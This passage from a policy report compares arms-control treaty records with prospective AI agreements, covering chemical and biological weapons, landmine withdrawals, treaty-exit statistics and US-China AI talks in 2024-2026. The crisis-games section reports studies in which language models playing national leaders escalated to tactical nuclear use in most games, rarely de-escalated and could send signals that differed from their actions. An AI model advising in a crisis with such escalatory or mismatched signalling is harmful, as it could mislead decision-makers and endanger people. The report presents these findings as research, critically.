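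The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the parties, and any party can demand a challenge inspection of another. Wasil and colleagues explain that one can begin within 12 hours of notification and that the accused state cannot refuse. Three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council would have to vote to stop it. No party asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Even so, the parties destroyed all their declared stockpiles, with the United States finishing last in July 2023.

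Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, then worked out a disarmament plan with Washington. Syria joined the Convention that September, and by June 2014 it had given up its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Chelsea German's thesis, *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement*, credits the Convention with the unusually strong international response. The Convention supplied a ready procedure and inspectors, but Syria gave up the weapons only when it faced air strikes and Russia wanted a deal.

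The Syrian government soon used chlorine as a weapon. Chlorine has many civilian uses, such as treating water, so inspectors could not remove it all. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia disputed their methods and vetoed the renewal of their mandate three times that autumn, which ended the investigation.

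No OPCW member has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify the users of chemical weapons. Its new team also found Syrian forces responsible for attacks, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office there. The penalty was mild, given that people had been killed with sarin. The United States had bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018, without the Security Council's authorisation.

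No party left the Convention over Syria. The dispute between Russia and the Western powers prevented collective punishment, but investigators could still collect evidence once the members moved that work out of the Council. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new Syrian authorities let inspectors return. In 2025 the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites might have links to chemical weapons, but Assad's government had declared 27.

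### The allegations over Ukraine

In May 2024 the United States said that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and riot-control gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their positions. Russia denied this and accused Ukraine of using chemical weapons. Wasil and colleagues report that the OPCW at first considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no official inspection.

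Ukraine then asked the organisation for help. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, OPCW experts said that samples from the front line contained CS, a common tear gas, but their mandate did not include identifying who had used it. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russian use of chemical agents had become widespread. CS is legal for police to use against rioters but not for armies to use as a method of warfare, so finding canisters in a Russian depot would not by itself prove a violation.

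The consequences for Russia have been small. It had already failed to win re-election to the OPCW's council in November 2023, and the United States later imposed sanctions. Investigators' access to the scene often depends on who controls it. War on the Rocks contrasts the quick inspection after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in 2018 with the OPCW's inaction over alleged attacks by Sudan. Britain could invite inspectors to its own territory, but Sudan had strong reasons not to.

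### The Soviet biological programme

The United States unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969, according to a history by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories. Wasil and colleagues say that Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, though other estimates are lower. They also say that it produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missiles. Its civilian cover was convincing because some of its institutes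 made vaccines and medicines.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons facility and raised the matter in 1980, but they could not inspect the site. Some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been on a single day and found that most had been along a narrow line downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that tainted meat would not have produced.

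The defector Vladimir Pasechnik gave Britain detailed evidence of the programme in 1989. British and American leaders confronted Moscow privately in 1990 but did not publish what they knew, partly because they were trying to end the Cold War on good terms and did not want to weaken Gorbachev. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin said that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the Communist Party's chief there. He admitted that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the Convention and ordered it to end. Russia agreed that year to reciprocal visits with Britain and the United States, but foreign inspectors never got into its main military biological laboratories.

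### What Soviet officials believed about the United States

Many people in the Soviet programme thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior official in Biopreparat, later wrote that he had thought the American renunciation was a deception. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites with a delegation and found that the work had stopped. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted the delegation to report evidence of an American programme. He defected the following year.

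The former US diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that US intelligence had encouraged the mistake by using double agents to pass the Soviet Union false reports of secret American work. It is hard to know how much this influenced Soviet leaders. Some officials may have believed the story because their careers depended on the programme.

A public renunciation does little to reassure a suspicious rival, because a cheating state would probably make the same announcement. Suppose Soviet analysts had thought there was a 70% chance that the United States would keep a secret weapons programme. If they expected a cheating government to announce a renunciation 90% of the time and an honest one 95%, the announcement should have lowered their estimate only to 69%. The United States closed its weapons programme, but without inspections it could not easily convince the Soviet Union that it had.

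Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system for the Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States objected that a cheating state could still hide work in facilities it had no duty to declare, and that inspections could expose commercial secrets. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, because inspectors who saw enough to threaten companies' secrets might still miss a weapons programme.

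### Leaving the landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which people can set off by stepping on them. Russia, China and the United States never joined. In 2025, five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they were leaving.

| State | Notice of withdrawal | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
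| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

None of the departing states accused another party of breaking the treaty. They said that Russia had become a greater threat since invading Ukraine, that its army used mines freely, and that they needed every means of slowing an attack across their borders. They also promised to obey the other laws of war. Critics, including the Red Cross, replied that mines keep killing civilians for decades and that the departures would weaken the ban elsewhere. Norway, which also borders Russia, remained in the treaty.

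A party can leave the Ottawa Convention on six months' notice if it explains its reasons. It does not have to cite extraordinary events, as it would under the NPT. But if the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal cannot take effect until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when armies would be most tempted to lay mines.

This rule gives a threatened state a reason to leave before a war begins. Finland and Poland could leave in peacetime. Ukraine was already at war and could not, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Several parties objected that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they could do little to make a country under invasion comply. The United States had already agreed in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines.

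Leaving the treaty can also reverse much of its limit on a state's capabilities. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines to comply and has to replace them, but mines are simple and cheap to make, so the earlier destruction mainly delays Finland from using them again.

### Use limits and capability limits

States can often detect violations of a limit on using a weapon even if they never agreed to inspections. Doctors recognised mustard gas burns in Ethiopia, and UN specialists identified the agents Iraq used. But this evidence comes only after people have been hurt. Governments then have to decide whether to act, and they mostly failed to act when the violator was a useful ally or had a powerful protector.

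Capability limits can remove a weapon before anyone uses it. After Syria surrendered 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, it could not use them in later battles, however little it respected the Convention. But secret violations of capability limits are much harder to detect than the use of a weapon. The Soviet case shows that a very large programme can stay hidden behind civilian work for years if nobody is allowed to inspect it. Limits on possession and limits on use can support each other, because a government that has given up weapons has less to use if it loses interest in complying.

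### Rules on military AI

One idea in the UN's Geneva talks on autonomous weapons is to require a human to approve each attack. Like the Geneva Protocol, this rule would limit how weapons are used, but it would be harder to enforce because a violation might leave no distinctive trace. Mustard gas burns the skin and contaminates the soil, but a missile does the same damage whether an officer or a program chose the target. Investigators would need the attacker's computer records, which the attacker could alter or refuse to hand over.

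Fear of retaliation might still restrain two strong armies, as it probably did with chemical weapons in Europe in the 1940s. Each would know that the other could also stop requiring human approval. The rule would then work as a promise not to go first, and would give little protection to a weak opponent or a rebel group. It could also collapse over a mistaken accusation, since neither side could easily prove that its officers had made the decisions.

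In the Second World War, an army that had neglected gas needed time to make munitions and train troops before it could use it. Unreadiness would be a weaker obstacle to breaking a rule that drones need human approval, because an army that already uses them with approval might need only a software change to operate them without it. Rules about where machines may operate would be easier to check. If two states agreed to keep armed unmanned vessels out of a strip of sea, for example, each could see a violation without examining the other's software.

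### Compute limits

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of a compute limit that relies on promises. A state might stop large training runs and still fail to convince its rival that it had. Frontier training is easier to monitor than biology in one respect, because inspectors can count its specialised chips, whereas a weapons laboratory can use much the same equipment as a vaccine factory.

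Counting chips would therefore be more like verifying a declared chemical stockpile. As Syria showed, inspectors can count what a government declares and still miss other sites. A hidden cluster of chips might give its owner a decisive advantage, whereas a few hidden tonnes of sarin would not have let Syria defeat the United States. A ceiling on compute would at least avoid the problem of CS gas, because inspectors would not have to decide what a training run was for.

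The OPCW's 2018 vote suggests that an AI treaty should not assign fact-finding to any body where a great power has a veto. This would help most in a treaty with many members. In a treaty between only the United States and China, neither could outvote the other, and each would have to decide whether to accept findings against itself.

The landmine withdrawals show how a powerful outsider can undermine a treaty whose members are all complying. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China would join a compute agreement and that any states outside it would be much weaker. If the United States or China stayed out, the members' position would be more like Finland's. Finke also suggests raising the compute ceiling in steps, which could let members respond together to an outsider's progress without ending the agreement, whereas a total ban on mines has no such intermediate step.

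If negotiators copied Ottawa's rule against withdrawal during a war, the rule could keep a compute limit legally in force at a dangerous time, but it would also encourage a state that expected war to give notice early. That state's rivals could take the notice as a sign that it was preparing to fight, which would give them a reason to leave quickly too.

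## Treaty statistics, survey experiments and crisis games

Most of the treaties in the last three sections are well known because something went wrong with them, so they may mislead readers about how often agreements fail. Some researchers have instead counted withdrawals across thousands of treaties. Others have recorded the choices that voters, experts and language models made in invented crises.

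### How often states leave treaties

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, using records from the UN and other organisations. States ratified such treaties 32,021 times in the same period, or about 21 times for every withdrawal. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had ever lost a member. Older treaties lost members more often, perhaps because some had become outdated, though they also had more time to lose them.

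The count omits much of what matters for an AI agreement. Helfer left out treaties between two states, so the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty does not appear. The UN records many more exits from such treaties than from the ones he counted. He also left out withdrawal notices that states retracted before they took effect. A count of exits also can't show cheating. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention but never left it, so it would count as a state that stayed.

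Exits from arms-control treaties are much rarer. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that only North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 50 years. One exit is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If exits happen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over that period runs from about 0.03 to 5.6.

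Including other treaties adds only a few cases. The United States and Russia both left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over each other's territory. Russia also left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and Lithuania left the ban on cluster munitions. With the exits described in earlier sections, the total is little more than a dozen. Six were by neighbours of Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and three were by the United States under Republican presidents. With so few cases, and so many sharing a cause, no statistical method could reliably separate the effects of tension, technology and domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman found that states make few arms-control agreements, so there are few to leave.

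### Notice periods

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, compared the terms on which treaties let their parties leave. Finke used their sample to judge his own proposed notice period. Koremenos later found that treaties tend to have longer notice periods if they address an enforcement problem, meaning that the parties have strong reasons to cheat. Treaties tend to have longer waiting periods, during which no party may leave, if they address what she calls a commitment problem, meaning that a government may later regret its promise. Helfer (2019) summarises both findings in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*.

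A cap on AI training would have both problems, so past practice suggests a longer notice period than Finke's and a waiting period. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that a right to leave insures each member against a change in circumstances, while long notice keeps the others from leaving suddenly to exploit it.

These studies describe what negotiators chose, which may differ from what worked. Negotiators who expect trouble will probably ask for longer notice periods. Treaties with long notice periods could therefore end more often than others, even if each lasted longer than it would have with a shorter one.

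Helfer argues that making a treaty easy to leave attracts more members and may encourage them to promise more, but gives each member less reason to rely on it. A state that expected its rival to leave a compute cap early might keep a large stock of idle chips ready, which would alarm the rival.

### What predicts an exit

The largest body of evidence on why states leave is about international organizations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses news archives and other records to identify 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. It then looks for causes with statistical tests and case studies.

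States were more likely to leave an organization if their preferences had moved away from other members' or they were losing power relative to them. A declining state has a reason to bargain hard now, because it will have less influence later. Nationalist and populist governments were not systematically more likely to leave, and organizations with tough enforcement did not lose more members than others. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also say that one state's exit does not usually lead others to follow, though they had earlier counted this among the main factors.

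The arms-control cases fit these findings only partly. Japan's preferences had moved away from those of Britain and the United States by 1934, but Japan was not plainly losing power to them, nor was the United States losing power to Russia when it left the ABM Treaty. Nationalist officers also played a large part in Japan's exit, which is compatible with the statistics. Most nationalist governments stay in most organizations, so nationalism can cause a particular exit and still be a poor predictor of exits in general.

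About 90% of threats to withdraw are not carried out, but some of these are dropped because the other members give way. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and took back its threat before the waiting period ended. The share of threats that are sincere could therefore be higher than 10%. In the bargaining example earlier in the report, state B should refuse a concession if it thinks the chance that A's threat is sincere is below 20%, but the 90% figure alone doesn't show that the chance is that low.

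Suppose that out of 100 threats, 10 end in withdrawal and the other members respond to 30 more with concessions, half of which were to sincere threats. Then 25 of the 100 threats were sincere, and B should make the concession. Nobody knows the real number of sincere threats, so the low rate of withdrawals is a poor guide to how many states are bluffing.

About half of the states that withdraw later return. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice, and is now leaving again.

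In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that withdrawals generally cause an organization to end. In their later work, they say the risk is higher if the state that leaves is a founding member. The United States and China would probably both be founding members of any AI agreement that mattered.

All these results come from formal organizations with at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings. Many deal with matters such as timber or postal rates, where a member's exit rarely threatens anyone's security. The data also come largely from news reports, which would miss a threat a government made and dropped in private.

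### Do treaties change what states do?

Low rates of exit and violation do not prove that treaties restrain states, because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 want them. Half of those 20 will build them whether or not they sign a treaty banning them. Of the 80 uninterested states, 76 sign because they give up little by doing so, but only 4 of the 20 that want the weapons sign. The treaty then has 80 members, and at most 4 of them will violate it, even though it has not changed any state's decision to build.

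The treaty then has 80 members, of which 2 (2.5%) build a bomb, compared with 8 of the 20 states outside it (40%). Because of what researchers call selection, membership seems to make a state 16 times less likely to build a bomb, although the treaty has changed nothing in this example.

The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If governments signed a treaty limiting training compute after developers had lost interest in larger training runs, every party would comply, and the treaty would look like a success.

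The treaty may still deter some states that want the bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes two ways this could happen. Inspections and the threat of punishment might hold back a government that joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies. Or a new government with nuclear ambitions might inherit the treaty from its predecessor and stay in it because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. But a state that wants the bomb will pretend it doesn't, so researchers can't easily tell which states the treaty restrained.

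Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each state was to join the NPT in each year, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. According to CSIS, they estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a non-member 6.65%. If those chances stayed the same, about 11% of members and 50% of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons within a decade.

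This is strong evidence that the treaty mattered, but its strength depends on how well the matching accounted for what governments privately wanted. CSIS reports that a hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it, so a large hidden difference is possible. The dates of secret programmes are also uncertain, and few states have built a bomb. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the NPT to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

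Even if the NPT had a large effect, that would be weak evidence about an agreement between the United States and China. Most NPT members promised not to acquire a weapon they did not have and, unlike the United States or China, faced much stronger states that could punish a breach.

### When allies break their promises

Alliances are a useful comparison because war tests them directly. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues examined wars between 1816 and 1944 and found that states kept their alliance commitments about 75% of the time. In 2018 Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the record to 2003 and found a rate of about 50% overall and only 22% after 1945.

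In a further study, published in 2003, Leeds found that states were more likely to break their alliance commitments if their power or their domestic political system had changed since they made the alliance. Major powers and non-democratic states were also less reliable, perhaps because they lose less by breaking a promise. These findings are discouraging for an AI agreement, which would bind two major powers, one of them non-democratic, while the technology changed the balance of power between them.

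But selection probably makes alliances look less reliable than they are. Attackers are more likely to pick victims whose allies seem unreliable, and an alliance that everyone trusts may never face a war. The NPT has the opposite bias, because members that had no interest in the bomb make the treaty look more effective than it is. Either bias might distort the record of an AI agreement. States could sign only limits that require them to give up little, or a rival could test only the limits it thought others would not defend.

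Honoring an alliance also means joining a war, which demands much more of a state than continuing not to train a model. A state might therefore abandon an ally and still keep to an AI agreement.

### Why hawkish leaders ratify more easily

Politicians sometimes say that only a president with a reputation for toughness could have opened relations with communist China, as Richard Nixon did. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, asks whether arms control also requires such a president. It uses a mathematical model and four case studies of American treaties rather than a survey experiment.

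The difficulty for a dovish president is credibility. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 60% chance that the other country will keep a treaty. The senator values the treaty at 10 if it does and at −20 if it doesn't. The expected value is −2, so the senator votes no. If a hawkish president would sign only after learning that the other country could be trusted, the signature reassures the senator, who then votes yes. A dovish president might want to cut weapons whether or not the other country could be trusted, so the senator learns nothing about the other country from the signature and still votes no.

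In the model, a dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who has expert knowledge. The senator will want something in return, usually more spending on weapons the treaty does not cover, and would ask for little if the treaty was safe but a lot if it was dangerous. Other senators can see what the president conceded, so a modest concession reassures them even though they know it bought the endorsement. Kreps and colleagues call this extra concession a ratification premium.

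One list includes 15 arms-control agreements that the United States signed with the Soviet Union or Russia, sometimes with other states as well. All nine that Republican presidents signed won approval, compared with four of the six that Democrats signed. With so few cases, this difference is not statistically significant, and the votes of each party are more informative.

| Agreement | President who signed | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
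|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| ABM Treaty | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
| INF Treaty | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty on warheads | G. W. Bush (Republican) | 94–0 | 100% | 100% |
| New START | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 90% | 32% |

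Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a large nuclear modernization programme. Nixon also promised new weapons during the ratification of his 1972 agreements, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do" these things anyway.

Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain over SALT II. He was offering higher defence spending to win over Senator Sam Nunn and others when the hostage crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made senators trust the Soviet Union less. The concessions needed to win their support then became too large. In the model, a dispute can therefore defeat a treaty without changing anything about the weapons, because a reassuring endorsement requires larger concessions.

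The four case studies support the theory, but they can't rule out other explanations, since the presidents and the treaties differed in many ways. Kreps and colleagues also admit that hawkishness and partisanship are hard to tell apart. A Republican senator might have voted against New START out of distrust of Russia or to deny Obama a success. Either way, they expect growing polarization to raise the premium, especially for Democrats.

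The premium would be awkward for an AI treaty. A president might win votes for a cap on training by promising to spend more on chip factories or on military uses of existing AI. More chips would let the United States break out of the treaty faster later, so China would have good reason to object. The Soviet Union and Russia, by contrast, do not seem to have objected to the extra spending that Carter and Obama offered.

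The model explains how treaties begin. In the United States, leaving a treaty takes far less agreement than joining one. A third of the Senate can block a treaty, but Bush left the ABM Treaty and Trump left the INF Treaty without asking the Senate to vote.

### How voters react to a rival

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different stories and compare their answers. Random assignment avoids the selection problem because respondents do not choose which story they read.

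Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks used this method in 2010 to study support for preventive attacks. They told 762 British respondents about a country that was building nuclear weapons and had refused to stop. Support for attacking its nuclear sites was 34% when the country was not a democracy and 21% when it was. Respondents considered the same weapon more threatening when they had less reason to trust the government building it. Mistrust similarly changed the meaning of evidence in the inspection examples, though Tomz and Weeks did not vary whether the country had broken a treaty.

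Michael Horowitz found a similar reaction to military AI in two experiments with Americans, published in 2016. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Public opposition to such weapons might therefore weaken when a rival is suspected of breaking a ban.

Governments can also turn people against a treaty. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons showed 1,219 Americans official arguments against the treaty banning nuclear weapons and information about what other people thought. Both increased opposition to the treaty, but neither produced a majority against nuclear disarmament. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think politicians can appeal to some voters by presenting withdrawal as in the national interest.

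Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the advantage of hawkish leaders more directly. In their experiment, Americans approved more of a conciliatory policy if the president pursuing it had a hawkish reputation. This result fits the Senate cases that Kreps and colleagues studied, even though voters and senators have very different information.

It is also unclear how much voters matter. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START. Most Americans supported the treaty, but 52% had heard only a little about it and another 31% had heard nothing. People's answers to a short invented story may also change after a real dispute has been in the news for weeks. Finke thinks public support for limits on AI is plausible in the United States and Britain, but there is little data from most other countries. Surveys in those two countries provide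 no evidence of how Chinese officials would respond to an American violation.

### Games about an AI race

In a crisis game, players act as governments or companies and respond to one another's moves, an interaction that a survey can't reproduce. The best-known game on this subject is Intelligence Rising, in which players direct states and AI developers as the technology advances. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described what its facilitators observed in 43 games over four years.

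In the facilitators' account of these games, published in 2024, players often negotiated international agreements, and the agreements often came under strain. Races between developers were destabilizing, poor cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These findings rest on the facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison, so they can't be used to reliably estimate how often agreements failed. AI has also advanced so much since the games that the account is now mainly useful as a historical baseline.

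These games share some weaknesses with the smaller set of AI exercises that Abecassis watched. The designers decide how quickly AI advances and how well sabotage works, and the players have a few hours to do things that would take governments years. Players who know that the game is about to end also have less reason to protect an agreement, which corresponds to a low discount factor in the repeated game described earlier in the report.

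### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can run many more games if language models replace the human players. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models, which all now have newer successors, played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match.

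At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks on the opponent's country were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. After one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated only 18% of the time. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

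Payne's simulation also included accidents, which made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen, in 86% of the games. The opposing model was shown only the action, not that its severity was accidental. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive in games with a deadline. A notice of withdrawal from a treaty creates a similar deadline, though Payne did not test one.

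The 95% figure comes from only 21 games. Even if each game were an independent trial, the true rate for these models in this scenario could be as low as about 76%. A different prompt or list of available actions might also change the rate. Models also have no cities to lose, and they were trained on a great many stories in which crises end in war.

Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts, working in teams, respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play similar teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices but differed considerably on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive.

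These studies therefore mainly show what might happen if governments asked AI systems for advice in a crisis. An AI adviser that treated every concession as a defeat could make a dispute over an AI agreement harder to settle. Payne's results are weak evidence of what governments themselves would do, because human leaders have been through several nuclear crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon.

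### Agreement and conflict between the methods

The statistics, surveys and games with human players all suggest that a state's willingness to keep an agreement depends heavily on what it thinks its rivals are doing. States leave organizations when their preferences diverge from those of other members, survey respondents support a weapon more readily when others are developing it, and players in AI games race when they fear falling behind.

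The methods lead to different conclusions about how fragile agreements are. In the treaty statistics, states rarely withdraw, and most threats to withdraw don't lead to withdrawal. In the games, agreements are often at risk of failing, and Payne's models usually responded to threats by escalating. The results differ partly because most treaties in the statistics go most years without a serious test, whereas game designers put a crisis into nearly every game.

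Both pictures could be accurate. Suppose a severe crisis ends an agreement half the time, and nothing else ever ends it. If such a crisis happens in 2% of years, the agreement has about a 10% chance of ending within a decade. If it happens in 20% of years, the chance is about 65%. New AI systems might cause a crisis every few years, so an AI agreement could be as likely as older treaties to survive each crisis and still fail much sooner.

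None of these studies directly tests how an AI agreement might break down. An experiment could do so by giving officials from several countries the same ambiguous report about a rival's data centre and randomly varying whether a treaty was in force, whether inspectors still had access, and whether the official's country was already in a dispute with the rival.

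## The record of AI accords so far

No agreement limiting advanced AI has yet been tested by a dispute between the states that signed it, but events in November 2026 came fairly close. The United States and China had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI. Three days before their presidents met, the United States tightened its controls on the chips China needs to build advanced systems.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

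The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them. American officials said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their controls on technology exports. The Chinese delegation objected to the controls anyway, and the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. Each side published its own account, and they announced no second round before Biden left office.

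In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, making it their best-documented understanding on military AI. The promise required little change from either country, since neither had announced any plan to let software launch a nuclear weapon, and the United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments. The agreement included no inspections. It also allowed both sides to use AI to interpret warning data or recommend a response, so a faulty system could still mislead the person making the decision.

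### The dialogue of September 2026

Trump revived the talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026, but AI barely featured in the results. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned the rivalry over technology. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed to an AI dialogue (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). By July, Chinese commentators were predicting that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI while preparing for the talks (Asia Times, 2026).

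On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Chip controls stayed off the agenda, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). But China's Commerce Ministry says the AI talks took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led them. This gave the AI talks senior officials who already met regularly, but a breakdown over tariffs could leave the AI talks without a venue.

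Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. Xi called for safeguards, while Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said what would count as an incident.

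The Chinese wording, reported in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), uses the ordinary term "artificial intelligence" but otherwise closely matches the American version. Both describe a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round due by November, but set no limits on what anyone may build.

### The chip rules of 16 November

American companies design the best AI chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted which ones China may buy. Washington says the controls protect its security and technological lead, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. When the Biden administration widened the controls in December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. The ban was a serious threat because China makes about 99% of the world's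 primary low-purity gallium. China suspended it in November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea.

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced further restrictions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that they also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Bessent's department had helped draft the curbs, so Bessent was both leading the AI talks for the United States and involved in the dispute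 that threatened them.

Rented chips would be a problem for a compute treaty as well, because a country could stay under the compute limit at home and train a larger model in a data centre abroad. Inspectors would have to know who was using the chips as well as where they were.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought guardrails were good, at least on a "minimal basis", but when asked what this meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, 2026). The next day he announced "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

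Bessent was more specific in a television interview on 20 November, but he described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second version is much weaker, because it would allow a general to approve an operation and then let drones choose hundreds of targets.

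The Chinese account is even vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions no specific limits on military systems.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
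|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: a human must be involved in major military operations | AI should remain under human control |

The United States and China have no joint text on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement Bessent described was missing from every written statement issued after the talks. The declaration that the two presidents made with Putin the same day was about nuclear risks. If a Chinese drone unit later fought without human approval, Beijing could say it had never agreed to human control, and Washington would have no document to show otherwise.

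### What happened after Shenzhen

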